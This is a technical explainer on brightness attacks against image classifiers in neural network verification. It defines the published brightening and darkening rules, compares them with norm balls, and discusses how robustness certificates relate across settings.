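# Brightness attacks on image classifiers: defining them, choosing their size and measuring robustness

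## Adversarial changes, norm balls and brightness rules

A brightness attack is a rule that determines which pixels in an image may change, based on each pixel's intensity, and what range of values they may take. An image-recognition network withstands the attack on a given image if its output stays the same for every altered image the rule allows. Such rules have served since 2018 as a benchmark in neural network verification, where researchers try to prove mathematical properties of trained networks. The original motive was changes in lighting, although the name suggests an adversary.

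### Images, networks and adversarial examples

A network takes an image as a vector, or list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three. Each number is an intensity between 0 (black) and 255 (full brightness), and many papers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Most early experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on a black background. An MNIST image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a vector of 784 numbers.

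A classifier takes such a vector, returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The network computes the scores in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. Most layers then replace every negative result with zero (the ReLU operation, max(0, x)). A semantic segmentation network outputs a map that labels every pixel with a class, for example "road" or "pedestrian". A small change to the input may alter only a small part of that map.

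Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does so correctly. But one can define robustness, the requirement that small changes to the input should not change the output. An adversarial example violates this requirement. It is an altered input that the network misclassifies although it classifies the original correctly. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, reproduce a well-known case in which a network labels a panda photograph a gibbon after a tiny perturbation.

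Whether a network is robust depends on the threat model, which is the exact set of changes that an attacker may make to an input. The input set is the set of altered images that these changes produce from one original image. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes to data, and lists brightness variation under corruption. A brightness attack has elements of both, since it is the worst case of a kind of change that also occurs naturally.

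### Norms and norm balls

The most common threat models limit the distance between the altered image and the original. For example, an image of four pixels with intensities (40, 120, 200, 250) might be altered to (40, 120, 203, 254), so the pixel differences are 0, 0, 3 and 4. Four measures of distance are in general use, and each gives a different value for this pair of images.

| Norm | Calculation | On the 0–255 scale | On the 0–1 scale |
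|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that differ | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute differences | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.027 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared differences | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.020 |
| L∞ | largest single difference | 4 | 0.016 |

(L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every difference leaves it unchanged. The literature uses the name anyway.)

A norm ball is the set of all images within a stated distance ε of the original. With the L∞ norm and ε = 4, each pixel may independently move up or down by as much as 4. With the L1 norm and the same ε, the absolute changes to all four pixels may add up to at most 4. The altered image above therefore lies inside the L∞ ball and outside the L1 ball, and a claim of robustness "at ε = 4" means little without the norm and the intensity scale.

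Balunović, Baader and colleagues observed in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that the certification methods of their time mostly targeted norm-based changes to pixels. A brightness rule defines a differently shaped set of images. For example, a rule might let any pixel at or above 190 rise to any value up to 255 and keep all other pixels fixed. If the original image is (40, 120, 200, 250), the set includes (40, 120, 255, 255), where one pixel has moved by 55, but excludes (41, 120, 200, 250), where the only change is one grey level in one pixel. No choice of ε gives a norm ball that matches this set, because any ball large enough to contain the first of these changed images also contains the second.

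### Local robustness

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) defines local robustness for a set of input images and a label. A network is locally robust if it gives that label to every image in the set. The property is local because it concerns only one original image and its altered versions, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on other images. The definition doesn't use distance, so it applies equally to a norm ball and to a brightness rule.

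The definition also doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that classifies a particular 7 as a 1 across the whole input set is locally robust there. Experimenters usually guard against this by choosing images that the network already classifies correctly. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) began with 100 such images for the digit experiments in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*. For segmentation, the same definition applies to each output pixel separately.

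Anderson and colleagues illustrate local robustness with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number x and computes h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2x + 1). The score for class 0 is 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, and the score for class 1 is −h₁ + h₂ + 2. At x = 0 the scores are 2 and 3, so the answer is class 1. The network is locally robust on the interval from −1 to 1, because h₁ is zero throughout and class 1 always leads by exactly 1. It is no longer robust if the interval extends to 2, because at x = 2 the scores are 8 and 6 and the answer is class 0.

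### Search, proof and estimation

There are three different things one can do with an input set, and they answer different questions.

A search tries to find a single failure. On the interval from −1 to 2, it would move x in whatever direction shrinks the lead of class 1, and it would succeed once x passed 4/3, where the two scores cross. Search methods for images work in much the same way, following the gradient of the network's scores. They are fast, and any failure they find is conclusive, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists, since it may have missed one.

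A proof covers the whole input set at once. For example, we can cover infinitely many inputs by observing that h₁ is zero between −1 and 1. For real images, this kind of reasoning is the only practical option because there are too many cases to try individually. Gehr and colleagues take an image of the digit 8 with 84 pixels bright enough to fall under their brightening rule, and calculate that 64-bit arithmetic can represent more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ altered versions of it.

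Wang and colleagues describe formal verification as giving lower bounds on adversarial robustness and adversarial testing as giving upper bounds. In the small network, the proof shows that x can rise safely to at least 1, and the failure at x = 2 shows that it cannot rise safely to 2. The true limit, 4/3, lies between these bounds.

Estimation measures how often failures occur by running the network on inputs drawn at random from the set and counting the errors. If the draws are uniform over the interval from −1 to 2, about 22% of them produce the wrong class. A distribution with most draws close to the original input of 0 would give a lower figure for the same network and set, so the failure rate depends on the distribution as well as the network. A sample without failures does not prove that none exist. Wang and colleagues classify this work as statistical verification and connect it with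 "probabilistic robustness", a weaker claim than local robustness.

### Certified, falsified and unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the output is correct for every input in the set. The verdict on an image, or on one output pixel of a segmentation, is "certified" if there is a proof, "falsified" if there is an example of failure, and "unknown" if there is neither.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a set that contains a failure. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves the property in every case. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to prove a true property, as the small network shows. Suppose a verifier tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. On the interval from −1 to 1, it computes that h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 3, so the score for class 0 lies between 1 and 4 and the score for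 class 1 between 2 and 5. These ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot rule out class 0 scoring 4 while class 1 scores 2. That combination can never occur, because both scores contain the same h₂ and rise and fall together, but the verifier has discarded this information. It therefore returns "unknown" for a network that is robust.

An analysis that uses only intervals can fail to prove many cases in which the network is robust. Gehr and colleagues tested their analyser on a nine-layer MNIST network with 60 brightening problems (ten images, each at six settings of the rule). It proved 11 of them with intervals alone, the Box method, and 43 with zonotopes, shapes that also record some of the ways quantities vary together. The network was therefore robust in at least 32 of the cases that Box could not prove.

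An analysis can also return "Unknown" when the network is not robust. Tran and colleagues compared an exact and an approximate version of their own method on VGG19, a large network for photographs. They used a very small set of images, 98% of the way from a photograph of a bell pepper to an adversarial version of it, rather than a set defined by a brightness rule. The exact analysis showed in 68 seconds that the network was not robust, and it produced an image that the network labels a strawberry. The approximate analysis returned "Unknown" after 64 seconds.

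The exact method was fast in that instance, but it often is not. In the worst case, the number of separate sets it must track doubles with every value entering a ReLU layer. In another of the VGG19 tests, it took 1,770 seconds, while the approximation took 197. Exact certification is NP-hard in general, according to the slides for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The tool in those slides returns either "Robust" or "Possibly non-robust", and the second corresponds to unknown, not falsified. Even a complete verifier returns unknown if it runs out of time.

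A "falsified" result is also worth checking. Anderson and colleagues' tool, Charon, combines search with proof, and its formal guarantee allows it to report "falsified" for an input that the network still classifies correctly, as long as the correct class leads by no more than a small preset margin. Running the network once on the reported image shows whether it really misclassifies that image.

### The lineage of the benchmark

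This line of work begins with software testing. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. To keep the test images realistic, some searches allowed only lighting changes, which meant raising or lowering all pixel values by the same amount. In one example, a driving network steers correctly to the left on a road scene but turns right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version of it. Using only lighting changes and 2,000 starting images per network, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 inputs that exposed a disagreement for each of three driving networks. These counts show that the search is productive, but they are not failure rates, and the program proves nothing about a network for which it finds no disagreement.

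Gehr and colleagues cite this work as their inspiration and try to prove robustness to the lighting change. Their formal definition lets each pixel above a threshold brighten independently, up to the maximum value, and holds the remaining pixels fixed. They let pixels brighten independently because shadows may leave only part of an image brighter.

Gehr and colleagues also call their property stronger than the one in DeepXplore, which is only partly true. Letting pixels change independently adds many images that a uniform shift could never produce. But a uniform shift also changes the dark pixels. Raising every pixel of the four-pixel image by 5 gives (45, 125, 205, 255), which the brightening rule excludes because the two darker pixels have changed. A certificate under their rule therefore does not cover the lighting changes of Pei and colleagues, even when those changes are small.

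The introduction to *AI2* describes another variant, in which the attack sets every pixel above the threshold to the brightest possible value. This produces a single altered image. In the four-pixel example with a threshold of 190, the formal definition allows 336 images with whole grey levels, including this one.

Anderson and colleagues reused the formal version in 2019 for 602 verification problems on seven networks, writing the threshold as τ. They credit the attack to DeepXplore, but the test in that paper differs from the one they ran. Their results also show why a verifier should include search. On the 585 problems that involved no convolutional network, Charon falsified 123, while the complete verifiers Reluplex and ReluVal falsified one and zero, respectively.

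By 2020 the term "brightening attack" was also being used for a change that darkens pixels. Tran and colleagues say their digit experiments use "the well-known brightening attack", but their rule darkens bright pixels almost to black. At one of their settings, a pixel of 250 or more must end up between 0 and about 2.5. Their percentages and those of Gehr and colleagues therefore describe different input sets, although the attacks share a name. In 2021 researchers extended the benchmark to semantic segmentation, where each input set requires a separate verdict on every output pixel.

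## Writing down the set of allowed images

To fully define a brightness attack, we must state which pixels it may change and which combinations of values those pixels may take. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the original image on the 0–1 scale and x′ an altered version. Pixel i is an attacked pixel if xᵢ ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Every other pixel keeps its original value. The examples below use the four-pixel image (0.98, 0.92, 0.60, 0.05) with τ = 0.9, so the attacked pixels are the first two.

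### Three published rules

In the brightening attack, an attacked pixel may take any value from xᵢ up to 1. Anderson and colleagues define the set as all images x′ that satisfy the following condition for every i:

(xᵢ ≥ τ and xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1) or x′ᵢ = xᵢ

In the example, the pixels at 0.98 and 0.92 may both rise to 1. Gehr and colleagues write the threshold as 1 − δ. Here δ determines which pixels may change and also limits the change, because a pixel that starts at 1 − δ or above cannot rise by more than δ.

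Tran and colleagues use a rule we can call near-blackout darkening. An attacked pixel must end up between 0 and δxᵢ, where δ is a small fraction. With δ = 0.01, one attacked pixel can range from 0 to 0.0098 and the other from 0 to 0.0092. The pixel at 0.60, which the rule doesn't change, becomes the brightest in the image.

*Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson, 2023), a collection of verification problems for segmentation networks, uses a much milder darkening rule. The rule lowers bright pixels by at most one grey level out of 255, so an attacked pixel ranges from xᵢ − 1/255 to xᵢ. The paper sets the threshold at 150 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.588, so the pixel at 0.60 (grey level 153) would also be attacked.

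| Rule | Range of an attacked pixel | Pixel at 0.98 | Pixel at 0.92 | Original image in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening | [xᵢ, 1] | 0.98 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 | yes |
| Near-blackout darkening, δ = 0.01 | [0, δxᵢ] | 0 to 0.0098 | 0 to 0.0092 | no |
| Slight darkening | [xᵢ − 1/255, xᵢ] | 0.976 to 0.98 | 0.916 to 0.92 | yes |

Every set in the table is a box, assuming that each attacked pixel varies independently. In a box, each pixel has its own lower and upper limit, and any combination of values within those limits is allowed.

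Whether the attack includes pixels exactly at the threshold can change the verdict. Pal and colleagues attack only pixels above the threshold, whereas the formulas of Anderson and colleagues and Tran and colleagues also include pixels exactly at it. If no pixel reaches the threshold, the set contains only the original image and the certificate is trivial. A test report should therefore give the number of attacked pixels along with the verdict.

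All three rules also let a pixel take any real value in its range, while an ordinary 8-bit image file holds only whole-number grey levels. A certificate for the full range also covers the whole-number levels, but a counterexample may contain a pixel at 253.4, which no such file can store. If only whole-number levels matter, there may be few enough images to run the classifier on every one. Slight darkening gives each attacked pixel two possible levels, so five attacked pixels produce 32 images. Near-blackout darkening with a threshold of 250 and δ = 0.01 gives each attacked pixel three possible levels (0, 1 and 2), so fifteen attacked pixels produce about 14 million images.

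### How the sets relate to norm balls

A certificate for a norm ball also covers every set inside the ball. For two of the three rules, a small L∞ ball around the original image is enough to contain all the allowed images.

Under the brightening rule, an attacked pixel rises by at most 1 − xᵢ, which is no more than 1 − τ, and the other pixels stay the same. The set therefore lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 1 − τ, which is 0.1 in the example. The radius can be smaller for a particular image. Here the dimmest attacked pixel is at 0.92, so a radius of 0.08 is enough.

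A network may fail on the ball of radius 0.08 and still withstand the brightening attack, because the ball contains images that the attack cannot produce. In the ball, the pixel at 0.60 can take any value between 0.52 and 0.68, and the bright pixels can get darker as well as brighter. So if a verifier cannot certify the ball, it is still worth running it on the brightening set.

For other norms, the radius depends on the number of attacked pixels, k. The L1 distance can reach k(1 − τ) and the L2 distance (1 − τ)√k. For the image of an 8 that Gehr and colleagues use, with 84 attacked pixels and δ = 1 − τ = 0.085, these limits are 7.14 and about 0.78. The L∞ limit is 0.085 regardless of how many pixels change.

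For every threshold τ, the images allowed by slight darkening lie inside the L∞ ball of radius 1/255 around the original image. Certifying that a classifier is robust on that ball therefore proves it is robust to slight darkening at every τ.

Near-blackout darkening is different, because the original image isn't in the set when δ is below 1 and at least one pixel is attacked. Each attacked pixel must fall by at least (1 − δ)xᵢ, so every image in the set is at an L∞ distance from the original of at least (1 − δ) times the value of the brightest attacked pixel. In the example this is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. An L∞ ball around the original needs a radius of about 0.97 to include even one image in the set, and 0.98 to include them all.

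No useful certificate has such a radius. The L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey image, in which every pixel is 0.5, because no intensity between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. If a network had certificates of radius 0.5 for a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7, each with its correct label, it would have to label the grey image both 3 and 7. A network can therefore have certificates this large for images of at most one class. With τ = 0.9, near-blackout darkening needs a radius of at least 0.5 for every δ below about 0.44, and Tran and colleagues set δ to 0.05 or less.

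The near-blackout set is small and lies around the blacked-out image (0, 0, 0.60, 0.05), rather than around the original. We get the blacked-out image by setting the attacked pixels to zero, and every image in the set is within an L∞ distance of 0.0098 from it. An ordinary L∞ certificate of radius 0.01 around the blacked-out image would therefore cover the attack, provided that it certifies the original image's label.

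This also allows a quick check before any verification, which is to run the network on the blacked-out image. That image belongs to the set, so if the network mislabels it, the attack has succeeded and no verifier is needed. If the network labels it correctly, the verifier only has to show that the label stays the same under very small changes to the blacked-out pixels.

Neither darkening rule covers moderate darkening. The image (0.49, 0.46, 0.60, 0.05), whose bright pixels are at half their original intensity, is in neither set. We can include it by setting δ = 1 in the near-blackout rule, which lets each attacked pixel take any value from 0 to xᵢ. The resulting set contains the original image and, for the same threshold, everything that either darkening rule allows. It is also much larger, which makes robustness harder to certify.

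### When one certificate implies another

Experimenters usually run an attack at several settings. If the set of images allowed at one setting contains the set allowed at another, a certificate for the larger set also holds for the smaller one, and any counterexample in the smaller set is also in the larger one.

Brightening sets grow as the threshold τ falls. If we lower τ from 0.9 to 0.5, the pixel at 0.60 is now attacked and may take any value from 0.60 to 1. This range includes its original value, so every image in the old set is also in the new one. The same is true of slight darkening when pixels vary independently. Under these two rules, lowering τ therefore never reduces the failure rate, as long as the verdicts are exact.

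Near-blackout sets grow with δ, because the range from 0 to δxᵢ widens, but they are not nested in τ. At τ = 0.9 the third pixel of every altered image is exactly 0.60, while at τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 it must be between 0 and 0.006. The two sets are therefore disjoint, and a certificate for one covers no image in the other. More generally, the sets for two thresholds are disjoint whenever δ is below 1 and the lower threshold adds at least one attacked pixel.

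The sets of allowed images at different thresholds aren't nested, so near-blackout results need not get worse as the attack covers more pixels. With δ = 0.005, Tran and colleagues certified their largest digit network on 99, 100 and 99 of 100 images at thresholds of 250, 245 and 240. The network may really fail on the one image left uncertified at 250. If the sets were nested, that image's certificate at 245 would prove it was robust at 250 too, and the missing certificate would only reflect the verifier's imprecision.

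The three rules allow almost entirely different images. For the same threshold, brightening and slight darkening share only the original image. Near-blackout darkening at the published widths shares no image with either.

### Brightening the dark pixels

The mirror case brightens pixels at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, only the pixel at 0.05 in the example is attacked. A slight version lets it rise by one grey level, to about 0.054. A drastic version mirrors near-blackout darkening and forces the pixel to be nearly white, with a range from 1 − δ(1 − xᵢ) to 1, which is 0.9905 to 1 at δ = 0.01. A third version allows any value from 0.05 to 1, so its set contains the other two.

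The results above also hold when we replace each intensity by one minus its value. The slight version lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 1/255. Every image in the drastic version is at a distance of at least (1 − δ)(1 − m) from the original, where m is the intensity of the darkest attacked pixel. This bound is about 0.94 here. For rules whose ranges include the original value, the set now grows as the threshold rises.

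The third version uses the same range formula as ordinary brightening, [xᵢ, 1], but is a far stronger attack. A pixel at 0.92 can rise by only 0.08, whereas a pixel at 0.05 can rise by 0.95. On MNIST it would also affect most of the image, because the background is black. The phrase "pixels may brighten up to the maximum" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which side of the threshold it applies to.

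### A general form

We can write all of these sets as the original image plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

x′ = x + ε₁·noise₁ + … + εᵣ·noiseᵣ

Each noise image gives a direction of change, and each coefficient ε has a lower and an upper limit. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) defines its attacks on segmentation networks this way.

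The brightening set uses one noise image per attacked pixel, with a 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. In the example, ε₁ ranges from 0 to 0.02 and ε₂ from 0 to 0.08. The same noise images give near-blackout darkening if ε₁ ranges from −0.98 to −0.9702 and ε₂ from −0.92 to −0.9108. A uniform change in lighting needs only one noise image, with a 1 at every pixel.

Every set of this form is a zonotope, which is convenient for verifiers that compute with zonotopes. Gehr and colleagues point out that a single zonotope captures the brightening set exactly. In the example, the zonotope is centred at (0.99, 0.96, 0.60, 0.05), and the attacked pixels vary by up to 0.01 and 0.04 on either side. Exactness matters because an approximate shape would include images that the attack doesn't allow, and the network might fail on one of them.

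Tran and colleagues use a broader form called an ImageStar, in which the coefficients may have to satisfy linear inequalities as well as individual limits. For example, we could require ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 0.05 in the brightening attack. Each pixel could then brighten within its own limit, but their combined increase could not exceed 0.05.

A limit on the number of changed pixels is harder to express. Suppose the attacker may brighten either of the two bright pixels but not both. The allowed set then includes (1, 0.92, 0.60, 0.05) and (0.98, 1, 0.60, 0.05), but not the image halfway between them, (0.99, 0.96, 0.60, 0.05), because both pixels have changed. Zonotopes and ImageStars contain every image between any two of their images, so neither can represent this set exactly.

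In the published experiments with a limited number of pixels, the set of allowed images therefore depends on who chooses the pixels. Hashemi and colleagues choose them at random from those above 150 in every colour channel and keep that selection fixed for the attack, which gives a single box. If the attacker could choose any five of 84 bright pixels, there would be about 31 million boxes to certify. Certifying the one larger box in which all 84 pixels may change would cover all of these, but it may fail even when the classifier withstands every five-pixel attack.

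In colour images, Hashemi and colleagues give each channel of a selected pixel its own coefficient, so the attack can alter the pixel's colour as well as its brightness. To keep the proportions of red, green and blue fixed, we would use one noise image per pixel, with entries proportional to the pixel's three original intensities. The range Hashemi and colleagues allow also extends down to zero, so their attack resembles near-blackout darkening more than slight darkening, even though it uses the same threshold of 150 as Pal and colleagues.

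### Shared and independent coefficients

In the box sets, each attacked pixel has its own coefficient. If all attacked pixels share one coefficient, they must change together, and the set shrinks to a line segment. For slight darkening with τ = 0.9, the segment runs from (0.98, 0.92, 0.60, 0.05) to roughly (0.976, 0.916, 0.60, 0.05). The point (0.976, 0.92, 0.60, 0.05), where only the first pixel has darkened, is in the box but not on the segment.

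A network can be robust on the segment but not on the box. Suppose the lead of the correct class is 0.002 − |x′₁ − x′₂ − 0.06|. On the segment, both pixels fall by the same amount, so their difference stays at 0.06 and the lead stays at 0.002. In the box, the first pixel can fall by 1/255 while the second stays fixed. The difference then changes by about 0.0039 and the lead drops to about −0.0019, so the network misclassifies the image.

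A certificate for the box also covers the segment, which lies inside it, but a certificate for the segment does not cover the rest of the box. The segment has one free parameter regardless of how many pixels it affects, while the box has one for each attacked pixel. Tran and colleagues used a shared coefficient in their bell pepper experiments, so each of their sets was a line segment. Its length was one or two ten-millionths of the distance between the photograph and its adversarial version.

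Sharing also means that the sets of allowed images are no longer nested. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 adds the third pixel to the noise image, so the segment points in a new direction. The old and new segments meet only at the original image, so a certificate at the lower threshold no longer covers the higher one.

One intermediate choice is to use a separate coefficient for each region of an image. A shadow could then darken the left half more than the right half, while the pixels within each half still changed together.

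### A mismatch in the 2023 benchmark

The benchmark of Pal and colleagues contains both versions. The authors take the idea of an attack with unknown but bounded coefficients from an earlier paper on segmentation, *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021). Their general equation has a separate coefficient εᵢ for each pixel, which gives a box. But their formula for the darkening attack has a single ε:

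x′ = x + ε·noise, with 1 − Δε ≤ ε ≤ 1

Intensities here are on the 0–255 scale. The noise image is −1 at every pixel above 150 and 0 elsewhere, so the formula describes a line segment. The segment begins at the original image only if Δε = 1. With Δε = 0.5, the intensity of every pixel above 150 must fall by between half a grey level and a full one.

The benchmark also includes an example specification file, the text file that defines the inputs a verifier considers. It describes a 4 by 4 pixel image in which 13 pixels have values above 150. The file lets two of these, both at 254, vary independently between 253 and 254, and fixes the other 11, including several at 255.

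The formula and the file therefore define different attacks. In the formula, all 13 bright pixels darken by the same amount, while in the file, two pixels each darken by any amount up to one grey level. With Δε = 1, the two sets share only the original image, and with a smaller Δε they share no images. A certificate of robustness to one attack therefore doesn't establish robustness to the other.

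It is unclear which version the experiments used. Pal and colleagues describe the input to their verifier as a pair of lower and upper bounds, which suggests a box. They also limit the attack to between one and five pixels, a limit that isn't in the formula. Anyone reusing the benchmark could avoid the ambiguity by certifying the box in which all 13 bright pixels vary independently by one grey level, since it contains both sets when Δε is at most 1. The file gives its bounds on the 0–255 scale, so they must be divided by 255 if the network expects inputs from 0 to 1.

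### Darkening rules called "brightening attacks"

Tran and colleagues call a darkening rule a "brightening attack". *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) also uses this name for an attack "which darkens parts of the input images".

These two darkening rules set different upper limits on an attacked pixel. Tran and colleagues limit it to δ times its original value, while Zhang and Xu limit it to 255δ, a fixed fraction of full brightness. For a pixel of 200 with δ = 0.05, the limits are 10 and 12.75 respectively. At the same threshold and δ, Zhang and Xu's set contains Tran and colleagues' set, so a certificate for the first also holds for the second, but the reverse need not hold. The difference is easy to miss at high thresholds. Tran and colleagues say that an attacked pixel may range from 0 to 2.55 at a threshold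 of 250 and δ = 0.01, but their formula gives an upper limit of 2.5 for a pixel at 250 and reaches 2.55 only for a pixel at 255.

The symbol δ is as ambiguous as the name. Gehr and colleagues use it for the distance between the threshold and full brightness, so δ = 0.085 selects every pixel at or above 0.915. In the rule of Tran and colleagues, the same value would leave the threshold unspecified and require each attacked pixel to lose at least 91.5% of its intensity. A result quoted only as "robust to brightening at δ = 0.085" could refer to either rule.

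Writing out the full range is safer, for example: "Pixels of 250 or more may independently take any value from 0 to 1% of their original value, and all other pixels stay fixed."

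## When a brightness attack is the right test

Researchers give four reasons for testing a network with a brightness rule instead of a norm ball. Two bear on how the network will cope with real lighting: light often changes some pixels greatly and others not at all, and a large change in intensity can leave an image's meaning intact. The other two are only about convenience. Proofs take less computation when the rule lets few pixels change, and adopting a rule that others have already used lets researchers compare verifiers.

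### Uneven changes in light

Albarghouthi gives the example of a handwritten 7 with a small white dot added. The L∞ norm describes this change badly because it bounds the difference in every pixel, while the dot drastically changes only a few. If the dot turns black pixels white, an L∞ ball that includes the altered image must have radius 1, so it contains every possible image.

Glare can do the same thing to a photograph, raising a patch of dark pixels to full brightness and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. But the standard brightening rule doesn't allow this either, because it changes only pixels that are already bright. With a threshold of 0.9, none of them can rise by more than 0.1. So although glare is a good argument against L∞ balls, it gives little reason to use this rule.

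Near-blackout darkening produces large, uneven changes, but it is hard to think of lighting that would cause them. A shadow dims everything it falls on, including dark pixels, by roughly the same proportion. Under the near-blackout rule with τ = 0.9, a pixel at 0.91 turns almost black while its neighbour at 0.89 stays unchanged.

Sensor saturation comes closest to the brightening rule. When exposure rises, pixels near the top of the scale reach 1 and stay there, but darker pixels also get brighter. For example, a 10% increase in exposure turns the four-pixel image (0.98, 0.92, 0.60, 0.05) into (1, 1, 0.66, 0.055). At τ = 0.9, only the changes to the first two pixels fit the brightening rule.

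### Large changes that keep the meaning

Testing within a small norm ball assumes that a change nobody can see shouldn't alter the label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, contrast such imperceptible attacks with perceivable ones, which change a feature such as brightness or rotation but not the image's meaning. People recognise a car at dusk, so a network arguably should too, even though the pixel values differ greatly from those at noon.

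The brightening rule passes this test, since making near-white strokes whiter never makes a digit illegible. Darkening passes only up to a point, because the bright pixels in MNIST are the digit itself. If the threshold is low enough, near-blackout darkening erases the digit and no label is correct. Someone has to look at the image to catch this problem, because running the network on it won't reveal it.

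Letting pixels change independently can also change what an image shows. Suppose each attacked pixel may take any value from zero up to its original one. An 8 could then lose only the strokes on its left and become a 3. The test would count the answer "3" as a failure even though it is correct. Anyone allowing a wide range of pixel values should therefore inspect the extreme combinations, including those in which only some of the attacked pixels change.

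### Cheaper proofs and shared benchmarks

A brightness rule usually lets far fewer pixels change than a norm ball does. In the image of an 8 that Gehr and colleagues use, 84 pixels may change, whereas an L∞ ball would let all 784 change. A zonotope needs one direction of variation for each pixel that can change, so the brightness rule's zonotope starts at about a ninth of the size of the ball's. According to the notebook *certification interval domain.ipynb*, a worked example for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, interval bounds take about twice as much computation as ordinary classification, while zonotopes can grow hundreds of times larger. Intervals are much less precise, so the notebook reserves them for small regions or inputs with few dimensions, and gives a pixel brightening attack as an example of a small region.

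This is a good reason to run a test that would otherwise be impractical, but it is not evidence that light behaves as the rule describes.

Much of the benchmark's use also comes from researchers wanting to compare their tools with earlier ones. Anderson and colleagues adopted the brightening rule "following prior work" so that they could compare their tool with that of Gehr and colleagues, and ran around 100 robustness problems on each network. Tran and colleagues used a near-blackout rule in their digit experiments, but switched to the original brightening rule, with δ between 0.005 and 0.015, to compare their method with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, on small colour photographs. The network in that comparison classified only 48 of the 100 chosen images correctly before any attack. That is too inaccurate for deployment, but researchers can still use the network to compare how much each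 verifier proves.

Such comparisons require giving both tools the same sets. Zhang and Xu did this by running a rival verifier, α-CROWN, themselves on the same 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST images.

### Independent pixels and coherent light

The main objection to the threshold rule is that real light changes neighbouring pixels together, while the rule allows one bright pixel to rise to 1 and an equally bright pixel beside it to stay unchanged. The verifier must therefore rule out errors on speckled images that real lighting could not produce. The network may misclassify one of these even if it classifies correctly under every real change in lighting. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, warn that replacing a coherent change with the smallest norm ball around it causes too many false alarms.

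One reply is that a proof for independent pixels also covers any coherent change in the brightness set. A coherent change is in the set if it leaves every unattacked pixel fixed and keeps each attacked pixel within its range. In the four-pixel image with τ = 0.9, a highlight that raises both bright pixels by 0.02 is in the set and gives (1, 0.94, 0.60, 0.05). A uniform shift isn't in the set, because it also changes the darker pixels.

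Lowering the threshold to zero would add the uniform shift to the set. But every pixel could then rise to 1, so every original's set would contain the same all-white image, and the network could be robust for at most one class.

The smallest box that contains every uniform shift between −b and b is the L∞ ball of radius b, because the two extreme shifts move every pixel down by b or up by b. Covering uniform shifts with a box, where each pixel varies independently, therefore means allowing every change in the norm ball that the brightness rule was meant to replace.

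The reply is more convincing for shadows of unknown shape. Suppose a shadow removes at most a fraction S of the light at any point. If each pixel can independently take any value from (1 − S)xᵢ to xᵢ, the resulting box contains every such shadow, whatever its shape and however soft its edges.

In either case, the reply applies only to proofs. A counterexample from a set that lets each pixel change independently may be one of the speckled images, so it doesn't show that the network fails under real lighting.

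### Models of coherent change

The alternative is to describe the coherent change directly. The simplest models have one free parameter each.

| Change | New value of pixel i | Free parameter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | xᵢ + b | b | all pixels move by the same amount |
| Contrast scaling | μ + c(xᵢ − μ) | c | pixels move in proportion to their distance from μ |
| Shadow with a fixed outline | (1 − s)xᵢ inside, xᵢ outside | s | pixels inside the outline dim in proportion to their intensity |

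In contrast scaling, μ is a fixed reference intensity, and c above 1 moves pixel values away from it. When μ = 0, the formula becomes c·xᵢ, which describes a change in exposure. The shadow model needs a separate proof for each shadow outline, so it suits shadows from a fixed object, such as a window frame, better than those from a passing lorry.

A verifier that accepts only an interval for each input can still handle a uniform shift. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer contains a copy of every pixel, fixed at its original value, and one extra neuron b that may range from −β to β. Connections of weight 1 carry b to every pixel, so the original network receives xᵢ + b. Only b varies, however many pixels the image has. *Towards Verifying Robustness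 of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced layers of this kind for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation.

The gain in precision can be large. Suppose a neuron adds 3 times one pixel to −2.9 times another. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the sum can change by up to 0.1 × (3 + 2.9) = 0.59. If both pixels shift by the same amount, also up to 0.1, the two effects nearly cancel and the sum changes by at most 0.1 × (3 − 2.9) = 0.01. An analysis that treats the pixels as independent gives the looser bound of 0.59 even when both must shift together.

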